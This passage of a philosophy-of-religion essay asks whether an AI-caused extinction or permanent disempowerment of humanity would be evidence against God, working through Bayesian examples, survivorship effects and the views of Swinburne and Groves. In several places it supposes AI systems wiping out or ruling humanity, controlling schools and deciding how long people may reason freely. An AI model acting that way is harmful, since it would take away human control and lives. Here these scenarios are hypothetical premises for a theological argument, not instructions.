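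On an equivalence view, then, extinction would be a much larger case of something God has already permitted. Its size might still make it surprising. Eight billion deaths is more than a thousand times the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and smaller evils may not lead us to expect one that large, just as yearly floods give people no reason to expect a flood a thousand times as deep. But if God exists, God lets everyone die eventually, and a quick and painless extinction would mainly change when people died. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead, and few people regard that as a special problem for belief in God.

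A slow extinction might bring a new kind of suffering even on an equivalence view. People dying in a war can hope that their children will outlive it, but people who knew that everyone was dying could not have that hope.

On a further-loss view, extinction would involve a kind of loss that no past atrocity has, so history gives us little idea whether God would permit it. This further loss does not by itself make extinction strong evidence against God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an argument based on how bad something is remains incomplete until someone explains why it would be wrong not to prevent it. Since the lost future is a loss to no one in particular, a critic has to say that a good God would prevent such losses anyway. That is plausible if God created human beings because it was good that human beings should exist.

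The permanence of an AI catastrophe would also be new, whether humanity was disempowered or went extinct. Every tyranny so far has ended or could still end, so we have no example of God permitting one that lasts forever. A believer might answer that slavery was permanent for everyone who died a slave.

Whether a believer would need a new explanation for human extinction depends on how they explained earlier horrors. The explanation that God respects human choices whatever the result would also cover extinction, but the explanation that God permits atrocities because humanity recovers and learns from them would not.

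### Who could draw the conclusion

After extinction, nobody on earth would be left to lower their estimate to 9%, so people could draw that conclusion only in advance or during the last weeks of a slow catastrophe. If there is life after death, the victims could consider the question there, but they would have better evidence, because surviving their own deaths would give them good reason to doubt naturalism.

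Disempowered people could draw the conclusion for as long as the AI systems let them. The loss would be new to the first generation, but their great-grandchildren would have grown up with it. By Callahan's reasoning, the great-grandchildren would learn nothing about God from one more year of it, though they might still learn something from the fact that God had ever permitted it. If AI systems ran the schools, the great-grandchildren would also have to wonder how far to trust what they had learned about God.

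In the worked example, humanity's survival raises the probability of God from 50% to 52%. But after a near miss, only survivors can ask what survival shows, so whoever asks will find that humanity has survived, whether or not there is a God. If they allow for this fully, they should leave the probability at 50%.

That may be too strict. A patient who wakes from an operation that kills nine people in ten could not have observed her own death, but she can still reasonably suspect that she had an unusually good surgeon. The disagreement hardly matters when the change is only two percentage points. If humanity survived ten such dangers in a row, the simple calculation would raise the probability of God to 72%, while the strict one would leave it at 50%. By then, though, survivors would have a more ordinary explanation, that the danger had never been as high as 10%.

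### Whether a risk is already evidence

Since no catastrophe has happened, people now have evidence only of a risk. It may seem that this should already lower the probability of God a little, but in the worked example it can't. Someone who thinks theism and naturalism equally likely should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5.5%, halfway between 1% and 10%. They therefore expect a 5.5% chance of dropping to about 9% and a 94.5% chance of rising to about 52%. The average of these results, weighted by their chances, is

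0.055 × 9.1% + 0.945 × 52.4% ≈ 50%,

which is where they started. To lower the figure now because of what might happen later would be to count the catastrophe as evidence before it had occurred.

People can already see that they may soon be able to build an AI that would kill them all, and that some of them are racing to build it. This could be evidence against God if a good God would be unlikely to let things get this far. A critic might argue that endangering people is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, just as a man who speeds past a school as children are leaving wrongs them even if he doesn't hit any of them.

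Suppose, again only for illustration, that a species like ours had a 30% chance of reaching this point if God exists and a 40% chance if not. Learning that we had reached it would lower the probability that God exists from 50% to 43%. Swinburne might swap the two figures, because he thinks a good God would want to give people serious responsibility. The probability would then rise to 57%. Groves expects humanity to come to the brink before Christ returns, so he would not be surprised to find us there.

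A worse forecast would also make survival stronger evidence for God on Groves's view. If the chance of extinction were 50% on naturalism and still zero if God exists, survival would raise the probability of God to 67%, ignoring the complication that only survivors can ask the question. Survival would be much weaker evidence for a follower of Swinburne, who thinks God leaves people free to fail, because a worse forecast would then raise the chance of extinction even if God exists.
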